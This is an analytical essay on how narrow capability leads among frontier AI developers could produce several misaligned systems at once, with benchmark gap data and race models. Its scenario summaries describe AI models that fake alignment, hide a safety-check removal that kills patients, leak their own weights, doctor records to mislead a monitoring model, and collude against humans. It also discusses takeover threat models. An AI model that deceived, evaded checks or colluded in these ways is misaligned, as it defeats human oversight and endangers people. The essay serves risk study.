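# Small capability leads and the risk of several misaligned frontier AI systems at once

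## What small leads, misalignment and multipolarity mean

A few companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. When the leading company is only weeks or months ahead, its rivals can soon build whatever it has built, including a dangerous system. Early writing on the risk that AI might escape human control dealt mostly with one runaway system, but in a close race several companies could each produce one within the same year or even the same few months. Whether people would fare better or worse against several than against one depends mainly on how alike the systems would be and how they would treat one another, questions the early writing left aside.

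*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is set in 2027 and begins with three invented American companies. OpenBrain is about a month ahead of NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs in AI research, and a Chinese company, DeepCent, trails by more than six months. By late summer each American company is using a powerful new model internally. NeuroMorph has retrained its model after an earlier version caused deaths in a hospital. The retraining seems to have worked, but the company cannot rule out that the bad behaviour has only become harder to detect. OpenBrain does not slow down despite rumours that its model fakes good behaviour. Elaris is satisfied with its own results. NeuroMorph devotes 9 per cent of its computing power to safety, OpenBrain 3 per cent and Elaris 7 per cent, and nobody has verified the goals of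 any of the three systems.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a story on the forum LessWrong, is accompanied by diagrams that use colours to show how far each system shares its developer's aims. In April, Elaris's model is "mostly aligned" and the others are "misaligned but mostly instruction-following". Readers therefore know more than the story's characters do, and real developers have no such labels.

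### The basic terms

A *lead* is the time a trailing developer needs to reach the leader's current level. A *follower* is a developer that trails but is still at or near the frontier, as NeuroMorph and Elaris are. Measuring leads in months makes them easy to compare with the time other things take, such as a safety investigation, but the advantage a month gives can vary. Carlsmith (2021) pointed out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that when capabilities climb very fast, a shorter lead may amount to a larger advantage in power. A lead can also shrink suddenly through theft. In the scenario, Chinese hackers steal OpenBrain's model, and DeepCent makes up most of its six-month lag without having done the research.

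A system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. The hospital deaths in the story show how this differs from an ordinary bug. NeuroMorph's model was updating the software that dispenses medication. It removed a safety check to make the program faster, and four patients died of overdoses. The company's researchers then found from the model's reasoning records that it had been aware of the danger and had gone ahead without telling the engineers. It pursued speed because it had been rewarded for speed in training.

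Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, confines his report to misalignment that leads a system to seek power in ways nobody intended. His reason is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so a capable system with the wrong goal may well work against the people who try to correct it. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Verification is difficult for the same reason, because a system that is trying to get released has good reason to behave well in tests, whatever its goals are.

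Misalignment across several developers' systems is *independent* when learning that one system is misaligned gives us no evidence about the others, and *common-cause* when shared data, methods or mistakes make systems fail together. Carlsmith expects some correlation even between developers who never coordinate, because they all face the same technical problem, which may be easy or hard for all of them.

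Misalignment becomes a threat to human control at the *dangerous threshold*, the level of capability at which a misaligned system could seriously attempt to take power from humans. This level depends partly on the surrounding world, so a test score alone can't identify it. Carlsmith's framework, set out in a 2025 essay, shows this by comparing a system's best "rogue" option with its best cooperative one. The comparison depends on how good the system considers cooperation, how much it would value the power it might win, how much it dislikes the steps it would have to take, how bad failure would be, and how likely success is.

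Suppose a system values a successful bid for power at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 60, and has no qualms about the means. On average, an attempt is then better than cooperating only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If a rival company's system begins its own bid, continued cooperation may be worth only 30, because the rival might soon own everything. The break-even chance then drops to 30 per cent, and the disorder may also make success more likely. A second dangerous system can therefore add its own risk and also give the first a reason to act, though nothing about the first has changed. Carlsmith similarly argues in an earlier report that misaligned systems may behave well long after their release, until the activity of *other* misaligned systems has disrupted society enough to change their incentives.

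The *window* starts when the first system crosses the dangerous threshold and ends when an event such as a takeover, a shutdown or an enforced halt to development decides the outcome. During the window, people live in what Carlsmith's essay calls a condition of global vulnerability. They stay in control only because the AI systems do not choose to seek power, because efforts to restrict those systems are succeeding, or both.

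An *AI takeover* is an outcome in which AI systems with goals humans would reject make the most consequential decisions about the future. This definition does not require violence or human extinction, and it leaves open how many systems make the decisions. A *decisive strategic advantage*, a concept from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is a lead in power large enough for one agent to dominate all its rivals, human and artificial. A system with this advantage could carry out a takeover alone, but several systems could also do so together without any one of them having it.

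Three variables are enough to tell the best-known AI takeover stories apart. The first is speed, meaning whether capabilities jump much faster than past progress would suggest, and the second is the number of systems that take over. The third is alignment, meaning which wrong goals the systems have and whether those goals came from a badly chosen training objective or from training that instilled something other than its objective. In the classic story, a single system becomes superintelligent very quickly in a world much like today's. Andrew Critch's "flash economy" is also fast, but several systems rise together over some months and divide up the Earth to avoid fighting over it. Paul Christiano has written slow stories with many systems. Daniel Kokotajlo has written a slow one in which a single system buys more and more hardware until it can defeat all opposition. These variables don't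 cover how similar the systems are or how they deal with one another, which is most of what matters when leads are small.

### Three meanings of "multipolar"

A situation with several centres of power is usually called *multipolar*, as opposed to *unipolar*. People who write about AI use "multipolar" for at least three different things, and arguments go wrong when a fact about one is mistaken for a fact about another.

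"Multipolar" often describes the number of developers in the AI industry. Chatham House, the London policy institute, foresees a "multipolar" AI industry that one or two actors would struggle to dominate. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* makes the same distinction in different terms, contrasting "centralised" development under one dominant actor with "decentralised" development by competitors.

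Multipolarity can also describe the takeover itself, in which case it depends on how many AI systems take part. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith counts a system as a participant if it actively chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help bring about a takeover. By that test, a system that a rebellious model merely tricks or hacks is a tool and isn't counted.

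Finally, the word can describe who is left afterwards. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future, and multipolar if several do so through their cooperation or rivalry. These meanings are easy to mix up. In a single list of arguments, the forum post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* contrasts a "unipolar organization" with a "multipolar ecosystem" and then applies "multipolar" to a world of rival powers with civilization-destroying weapons.

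Each kind of multipolarity can occur without the other two. Suppose that, of the three invented companies, OpenBrain has the system that crosses the dangerous threshold first, and it seizes control within two weeks, before either rival's model can resist. There were three developers at the frontier, but only one system took over and only one power remains.

In a variant of the story where OpenBrain has no competitors left, the company runs a new model beside an older one with different goals. Together the models disable the humans' means of control, and then the new model deletes the older one. Only the takeover is multipolar here, because one company built both models and only one of them survives.

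Or suppose OpenBrain is again alone with a single rebellious model, which copies itself onto so many computers that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet. People decide to live with it, and they and the model each keep part of the world's power. In his report, Carlsmith describes such compromises but doubts that they would last, because a system that has already sought power successfully would have reason to continue. While the compromise holds, though, there are several powers, even though there was only one developer and one rebellious system.

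Counting misaligned systems is harder than these stories make it look. A company may run hundreds of thousands of copies of one model, and if the copies share their goals and coordinate well, it makes more sense to treat them as one agent. In the AI Futures scenario, OpenBrain's next model, Agent-4, leaks its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and more than a dozen governments begin to use it. This sharply increases the number of hosts without adding any rival goals. An outcome can also count as a takeover even if no system passes Carlsmith's test for taking part. In one of Christiano's stories, people hand over more and more decisions to systems that pursue crude targets, such as fewer *reported* crimes, until human wishes no longer count for much. Arguably, none of those systems ever plans to take over.

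Whether one misaligned AI system or several take power may matter less to humans than it seems. Carlsmith's report argues that many misaligned systems of similar strength could compete and cooperate in complicated ways, with none of them ruling the world, and the result could still be an existential catastrophe, because "what matters is whether *humans* have been left out." He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in what happens to the planet even though no single person or institution governs it. Elsewhere he calls comparisons with chimpanzees suggestive but far from airtight, since chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people do shape the AI systems they build. This difference weakens the analogy as a forecast, but not the narrower claim that a group can lose its power to many rivals as thoroughly as to one.

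How reassuring it is to have several frontier systems therefore depends on whether any of them are aligned. Carlsmith considers humanity's position tenuous if practically all of the most capable systems seek power in misaligned ways and those systems also drive most of the world's economic and technical growth. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge multipolar outcomes safer than unipolar ones, but they assume that some of the superintelligences are aligned and can advocate for humanity. The two views are compatible, but they start from different empirical assumptions about whether a second or third developer would succeed at alignment where the first had failed.

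### How rival systems could treat one another

Three relations between rival systems are possible, and the same pair of systems may pass from one to another within weeks.

In *conflict*, rivals attack or threaten each other to get more for themselves. War is destructive, so there are usually some ways of dividing what is in dispute that every party would prefer to fighting. These make up the *bargaining range*. A deal within this range can still fail because of a *commitment problem*, in which one party expects to grow stronger and cannot credibly promise to honor the deal once it has.

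*Collusion* is cooperation between AI systems against the interests of the humans they are meant to serve. In the scenario, Agent-4 and DeepCent's model collude, but they face a commitment problem from the start because each would do best to cooperate now and betray the other later. They respond by merging their operations so closely that neither can do without the other. A bargain that averts a war between two misaligned systems may therefore be the worst outcome for humans. *Peer-preservation* is a related but milder behavior in which a model acts without instruction to keep another model from being shut down.

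A system acts as a *check* on another when it limits the other's harmful conduct by reporting, opposing or deterring it. In the story, the American government tries to arrange this by ordering Agent-4 and Elaris's model to examine each other. Elaris's model correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has already doctored its own records, and it raises suspicions about Elaris's model, so the human scientists who read both sets of findings cannot be sure which model to believe.

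Carlsmith's 2025 essay also warns that any plan that relies on powerful AI agents to restrain one another could fail in two ways. The systems might cooperate against humans, or each might "go their own way" and stop taking instructions, without any agreement between them. Such a plan has to work in both cases, and preventing secret messages between systems helps only with the first.

A small lead causes trouble only if several other conditions hold. The lead must be shorter than the window between the first dangerous system's arrival and the point when it wins or people stop it. The follower must either miss the signs that the leader's system has gone wrong or continue despite them. Its own system must also be misaligned, and it matters whether the two systems share a cause, because systems with the same fault may escape detection by the same tests, while systems with unrelated goals have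 more reasons for conflict. If all these conditions hold, it becomes important whether the systems would fight, collude or check one another, how many powers would remain, and whether humans would be among them, which is the question Carlsmith put first. Evidence on one of these steps can be strong while the next rests on little more than argument.

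## How far apart the leading developers are: the measurements

Researchers can estimate how far one developer leads another because companies release their models and outsiders test them. But any single test distinguishes between models only for a while, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines 41 tests, or *benchmarks*, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

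### From test results to points

The index relies on overlap. When many models have taken the same two benchmarks, their results reveal which benchmark is harder. Epoch's statistical model uses these comparisons to estimate one number for each AI model, its capability *C*, and two for each benchmark, its difficulty *D* and its steepness *s*. It fits all of them together, on the assumption that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

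expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should get half of it right, a model at 160 should get 88 per cent and a model at 170 should get 98 per cent. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and the same steepness, the models at 160 and 170 should get 27 and 73 per cent. The harder benchmark separates those two models far better, so it carries more weight in ranking them.

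The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Some of those results come from the developers, who may pick flattering ones, so Epoch also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. These extra results don't help when a developer has tuned a model to the benchmarks.

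### From points to months

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score on the index has since risen by about 14 points a year, as Epoch AI found from its data of 1 September 2026. This rate converts a gap in points into time:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ 14

In September 2026 Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 and Anthropic's best model at 165. At 14 points a year, that 2-point gap is about 1.7 months of progress.

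Scores move a little whenever Epoch adds data, because Epoch fits all the models together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, which leaves the gap unchanged. But *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists Fable 5.1 at 166. Subtracting only scores from the same edition is safest.

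The margins of error are larger than the gap. On 1 September, before Astra came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5, and Epoch's 90 per cent interval for it ran from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval spans five and a half months of progress at the usual rate. If the errors for the two top models were independent, the uncertainty on the gap between them would be nearly four months in either direction, more than twice the 1.7 months in the example. This probably overstates the uncertainty, since some of the error is in the scale itself and shifts all recent models together. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduces a method that compares two models directly. Still, a 2-point gap is weak evidence about which company is ahead, though it is much better evidence that the two are close.

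The conversion also assumes that followers improve at the same pace as the frontier, which can be checked against Epoch's release dates. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it scored 7.5 points above the best rival model, which converts to a lead of more than six months. Google passed it in a little over three months. GPT-5.5 Pro had a converted lead of five months in April 2026, but Anthropic passed it after 47 days. The conversion can also underestimate a lead. OpenAI's o3 had a converted lead of only two months in April 2025, but no rival passed it for seven months, although xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points after twelve weeks. A converted lag of a few months could easily turn out to be half as long, or several times longer.

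### Each developer's lag

The table below uses Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. The fourth column converts each developer's distance from Claude Fable 5 into time, at a rate of 14 points a year. The last column counts the months between the day another company's model first reached a given score and the day the developer released a model that matched it, so it doesn't depend on that rate.

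| Developer | Best model (release) | Score (90% interval) | Months behind, by score | Months after another company got there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (June) | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 0 | got there first |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 0.7 | got there first |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (July) | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash (August) | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 4.6 | 5.3 |
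| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max (August) | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 (August) | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (August) | 155.2 (153.5–157.2) | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 (August) | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (June) | 152.0 (150.2–154.0) | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 (April) | 142.5 (139.7–145.3) | 17.1 | 16.3 |

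Two companies were nearly tied for first, and six more trailed them by four to six months. The order among those six is uncertain because their score intervals all overlap between 155.2 and 157.2. Google's figure depends heavily on which models it had chosen to release, since its best entry came from Flash, its line of smaller models.

A single release, Gemini 4 Argon, then changed Google's position. It scored 166 in October, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first. Mantell and Stewart called this result the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. By mid-October, three companies were within a few points of one another.

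Anthropic pulled ahead in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch's trend up to June had projected about 168 for that date, with a 90 per cent range that reached 174. The new model led Argon by 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the old rate, or less than five months if the frontier is now rising by 20 points a year.

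Seven months is likely too high an estimate of Anthropic's lead, because Google and OpenAI have also released newer models than Argon and Astra. On a different index, Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which is newer than Argon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI has since replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

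Other rankings agree more on which developers lead than on the order of those behind them. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes that second index, placed Anthropic first and OpenAI second, followed by Meta, xAI (under its newer name, SpaceXAI), Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. Google ranked seventh there within days of ranking fourth on the other index. Five days later, Artificial Analysis had Astra and Fable 5.1 tied.

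### How often the lead changed hands

OpenAI's GPT-4 led for almost a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026. The typical model stayed on top for about seven weeks. The count includes models that overtook one from the same company, so these figures don't show how often the lead passed between companies.

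The lead passed between companies nine times, according to a recount using the scores of 1 September. Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI three times, Google took it twice, and OpenAI regained it four times. In the other eight cases, one OpenAI model replaced another at the top. In an earlier edition of the index, the lead passed between companies eight times, because that edition places Claude Fable 5 a fraction of a point below GPT-5.5 Pro.

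OpenAI held first place for about 80 per cent of the days between February 2024 and June 2026. It had three stretches in the lead of roughly six to seven months each, while Google's two lasted 16 and 23 days. Some changes of leader rest on differences much smaller than the margins of error, and Epoch acknowledges that several periods in the lead would be longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. A company that rarely leads can still be close enough to matter, because the risk of several dangerous systems depends on how soon the second company reaches the leader's level.

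### The United States and China

On 1 September, the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 5.2 points below the best American one, a lag of about 4.4 months. The day before Kimi K3 came out, the best Chinese score was almost 9 points below the frontier, a lag of nearly eight months. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the gap was 3 points, or two and a half months. It had grown to more than six months by April, when OpenAI released o3. Chinese developers seem to catch up in jumps and fall behind between them, so the gap on any one day is a poor guide to the gap on the next.

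Kimi K3's September score is almost 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2's November score, which would put it about 14 months behind. The scores come from different editions, and Chinese developers have released newer models since Kimi K3, so 14 months is a rough upper estimate. Still, it suggests that the gap had widened again by late autumn.

People who use the models see a smaller difference. On the website Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In the week of 12–18 October, Gemini 4 Argon led with a rating of 1525 and Kimi K3 was the highest-rated Chinese model at 1488, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 37-point gap means voters would choose Argon over Kimi K3 about 55% of the time. IT之家 cautions that the votes reflect taste rather than ability. No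 OpenAI model was in the overall top ten that week, even though Astra shared first place on Epoch's index.

Benchmarks may also overstate the capabilities of some followers. Epoch AI found that the most capable *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. However, there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Several of the leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the same doubt applies to the figures for China.

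### Two developers crossing one threshold

For this risk, a more useful measure would be when each developer's system first gained a particular dangerous capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has provided one such observation, using a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in May.

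AISI's results therefore put the second developer about a month behind the first on a task clearly relevant to security. The gap between when the companies first had the ability may be different, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, before the May result, and Anthropic may have had Mythos Preview for some time before AISI tested it. One simulated attack is also very different from an attempt to take power. But this case has the advantage over any index of giving the gap directly in months, without converting from points.

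It also exposes a weakness of the index, which doesn't score every model. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April, it was 5.8 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, the best Anthropic model with a score. On the usual conversion, that put OpenAI five months ahead. In the same month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's attack, but it has no score in Epoch AI's published data. Anthropic may have been stronger at hacking than at other things. However, its Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro on the general index within seven weeks, which fits the simpler explanation that Anthropic was further along than its public releases suggested.

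### What public figures miss

An index can rank only models that people outside the company have been able to test or whose results the company has published. The Epoch data list both Mythos Preview and an unreleased mathematics system from Google without scores. Developers can use their newest models for their own research long before customers see them, so the true gap between developers could be larger or smaller than the public one.

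Safety precautions add to the delay. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to allow more testing after deciding that the model might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety rules. A model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. It later restricted another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. In tests, GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, PYMNTS reports. The abilities that matter most for a dangerous threshold are thus among those a company is most likely to withhold, so a cautious leader may even appear to be behind its competitors.

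A single score also hides uneven skills. Lee gives Astra 170 on mathematics benchmarks, a record, but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. OpenAI was ahead overall but about two and a half months behind in software engineering, if the same conversion holds there. Software engineering may be more important than mathematics, since it helps a company build its next model. Two systems with equal overall scores could cross a dangerous threshold at quite different times if one is better at the skills that threshold requires.

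Even a perfect measure of general capability would not measure the ability to take power. Epoch AI warns that other things people care about need not increase linearly with the index. When the index was new, the length of task that a model could complete, as estimated by the research group METR, doubled with each gain of about 5 points. If this still holds, a model with a 2-point lead can complete tasks about a third longer, and one with an 8-point lead can complete tasks three times as long. Circumstances also matter, so a system that is a month behind on benchmarks but has access to far more computers might be more dangerous than the leading system.

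### What could narrow or widen the gaps

Followers have several ways to catch up without repeating the leader's work. One is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Researchers also take their knowledge of methods with them when they change employers, and sometimes a follower only needs to learn that a method works. OpenAI introduced two reasoning models in September 2024, and just over four months later DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than both. The scores don't show how DeepSeek did it, but they do show that OpenAI got only a short head start from its new method.

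More computing power helps a leader, but it has not so far produced a lead of years, at least in released models. The United States has received about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart and colleagues, yet the gap between them was two to eight months on the dates above. Google designs its own chips, but on 1 September its best model was no better than Moonshot's. Computing power may matter more when a company needs to run very many copies of a system, particularly if those copies speed up its research on the next one.

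Restricted releases also protect a lead, since rivals can't distil a model that they can't query. If companies keep their most dangerous systems from the public, rivals should be slower to imitate those systems, even while the published gaps still look small. Restrictions do much less against theft, which can close the gap at once if the thief has enough chips to run the stolen model. The stolen model also has whatever goals the original has. A follower that catches up through its own research closes the gap more slowly, and its system may be misaligned in a different way or not at all.

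## From small leads to several misaligned systems: probability and race models

How many dangerous systems a close race produces depends on how the followers' lags compare with the length of the window. If the leader's system crosses the dangerous threshold today, a follower with a lag of *L* months crosses *L* months from now, provided the window is still open. This gives a simple count:

systems over the threshold = 1 + number of followers whose lag is shorter than the window

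Suppose four developers are placed roughly as in the AI Futures scenario, with a leader, two followers one month behind and one follower six months behind. If the window lasts two weeks, only the leader's system ever crosses. If it lasts three months, the two close followers' systems also cross, making three, and if it lasts nine months, all four cross.

Nobody knows how long the window would be. Suppose it lasts three months on average and is equally likely to close in any month that it is still open. A follower with a lag of *L* months then has probability e^(−L/3) of crossing before the window closes. That is 72 per cent for each of the close followers and 14 per cent for the distant one. Counting the leader, the expected number of systems is about 2.6, and the close followers contribute far more to it than the distant one.

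The count assumes that the window is independent of the followers, which is too simple. Shutting down the leader's system resolves little if two more systems are a month from crossing. But a frightening accident at the leading company might persuade governments to halt every company, and then the distant follower would never cross.

### When the leader speeds up

Two systems that cross the threshold at nearly the same time need not be equally powerful. A system capable of seizing power could probably also do AI research, so the leader's progress may accelerate once it has crossed. If the leader alone speeds up by a factor *s*, a follower *L* months behind still crosses *L* months later, but by then the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in *s* × *L* months at the old pace. With a lag of one month and a fivefold speed-up, the gap when the follower crosses would equal five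 months of progress at the old pace. On the Epoch index, at 14 points a year, that would be about 6 points instead of about 1.

If the follower then speeds up fivefold as well, the gap stops growing. The follower is still only one month behind by the calendar, but a month now contains more progress than before.

When AI progress accelerates, a fixed time lag can become a much larger capability gap. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates the engineering work of AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's baseline, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, and research with the same computing power is ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning. In the model, a follower on the same path but one month behind trails by about 1 per cent of the distance between the two levels at the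 start, but still has a quarter of that distance to go when the leader finishes. Gan chose the baseline numbers to describe a scenario and did not estimate them from data.

### Could a lead of months be decisive?

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff, with many companies advancing together, could give one of them a decisive strategic advantage. By "gradual" he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times as fast. In the industrial era, the world's best warships could be obsolete ten years later, so he thought a state with a thirty-year lead in technology could have conquered everyone else. At ten to a hundred times the speed, the equivalent lead would be about four months to three years. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology. He also thought a company could keep such a lead for the few years it needed, because spying and leaks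 would not speed up nearly as much as research.

Anthropic's lead of perhaps five months in November 2026 would barely fall within Kokotajlo's range, and OpenAI's lead of less than two months in September would fall outside it.

In a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew a central step of the argument. He had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 60 ideas that its rival lacks and the rival finds 30 a month, so the leader is two months ahead. If the whole field speeds up tenfold, the rival finds 300 ideas a month and makes up the 60 in six days. To stay two months ahead, the leader would need 600 ideas that its rival lacks.

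He compares the companies to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the car that set off three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead. The same happens when every company relies on its own secret discoveries. If nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the lead in seconds shrinks greatly.

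Private and shared speed-ups therefore affect the timing model quite differently. When only the leader accelerates, the followers cross the threshold on the same dates as before, but they are much further behind the leader in capability when they do. When the whole field accelerates fivefold before anyone has crossed, a one-month lag becomes six days. More followers then cross within the window, unless the AI systems also act five times as fast and the window shrinks in proportion.

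Paul Christiano objected to the original argument for a different reason. He argued that a company needs things from the rest of the economy, and that other companies have secrets too. A company that hoarded its discoveries and sold nothing would lose access to what the others had and fall behind those that traded. He accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could.

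Kokotajlo answered that small organisations often gain control of large ones. A company, or an AI system that had already taken over the company, might capture its own government through lobbying and worse methods, without having to fight it. He still thought that doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive advantage. He also granted that dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. If it does, a shrinking time lag is less reassuring than it looks, because the leader in the example has the same 60 extra ideas before and after the field speeds up.

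A lead of a month or two could be decisive if the leader's acceleration stays mostly private. That is less likely when followers learn from the same papers, hire the same people or copy the leader's outputs. Developers have caught up easily so far, which is evidence against a private acceleration, but AI systems did much less of the research during that period.

### How many of the systems would be misaligned?

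Suppose three systems have crossed the threshold, as in the three-month window, and each has a 0.3 chance of being misaligned. This number is illustrative, and nobody has measured the real one. If the three cases are independent, the chance that all three are aligned is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the chance that at least one is misaligned is 0.657. The chance that exactly two are misaligned is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, and the chance that all three are is 0.3³ = 0.027, so the chance of two or more is 0.216.

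Suppose that half the time the three systems have the same outcome, for example because their developers rely on the same flawed method. In that half, all three are misaligned with probability 0.3, and otherwise none is. In the other half, they are independent as before. Each figure in the middle column below is the average of the figures on either side of it.

| | Always independent | One fate half the time | Always one fate |
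|---|---|---|---|
| At least one misaligned | 0.657 | 0.479 | 0.300 |
| Two or more misaligned | 0.216 | 0.258 | 0.300 |
| All three misaligned | 0.027 | 0.164 | 0.300 |
| Average number misaligned | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A common cause does not change the average number of misaligned systems (bottom row), because each system still has a 0.3 chance of being misaligned. But it makes the systems more likely to share the same outcome. Cases with no misaligned systems become more common, which lowers the chance of "any", and so do cases where all are misaligned, which raises the chance of "all".

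Common causes therefore help if a single misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, since they cut the chance of having at least one from 66 to 48 per cent in the example. They make things worse if people's best hope is an aligned system that could oppose a misaligned one. If the leader's system turns out to be misaligned, the chance that at least one of the other two is aligned is 91 per cent with independent failures, but 45 per cent if the three systems share one fate half the time.

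The same assumption determines how much people should learn from a failure. If the systems are independent, discovering that the leader's is misaligned leaves the chance that the next company's is misaligned at 30 per cent. If there is a 50 per cent chance that they share the same fate, the discovery raises that figure to 65 per cent, so a follower that carries on after seeing the leader's system go wrong is taking a much larger risk than before.

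Common causes matter even more when each system is fairly safe. If each system's chance of being misaligned falls from 0.3 to 0.05, the chance of two or more misaligned systems is only 0.7 per cent when failures are independent. If the three systems instead share the same outcome half the time and are independent otherwise, that chance rises to 2.9 per cent, and the chance that all three are misaligned rises from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 40. A developer can reduce its own risk through its own work, but the chance of several failures at once may soon depend almost entirely on what the developers have in common. Comparative tests of different companies' models offer some evidence on how much the developers share.

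A longer window also raises these probabilities because it includes more systems. With nine months and four independent systems, the chance of at least one misaligned system rises from 0.657 to 0.760, and the chance of two or more rises from 0.216 to 0.348. Theft adds a system without adding a separate chance of failure, because the copy is misaligned if and only if the original is.

### Racing to the precipice

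So far the 0.3 has been fixed, as if developers took equal care whatever their rivals did. A close race might raise that number. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of how this could happen.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. The other teams' AIs have no effect because the race ends when the first team finishes.

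A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on the gap Δ between it and the second team. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning on those terms is worth *s* − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking does not pay as long as

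s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), that is, s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without risking its lead. If enmity is 0.5 and the gap is 0.2, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the gap narrows to 0.05, safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. This is the clearest formal statement of the worry about small leads, because the size of the lead directly limits how careful the leader can be. The limit applies even if the follower doesn't cut corners, because the leader has to allow for the possibility that it will.

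When capabilities are public, adding teams raises the risk of disaster because the top two teams are usually closer in capability. The average gap between them is μ/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams. With μ and *e* both at 1, going from two teams to five halves the gap from 1/3 to 1/6 and raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent.

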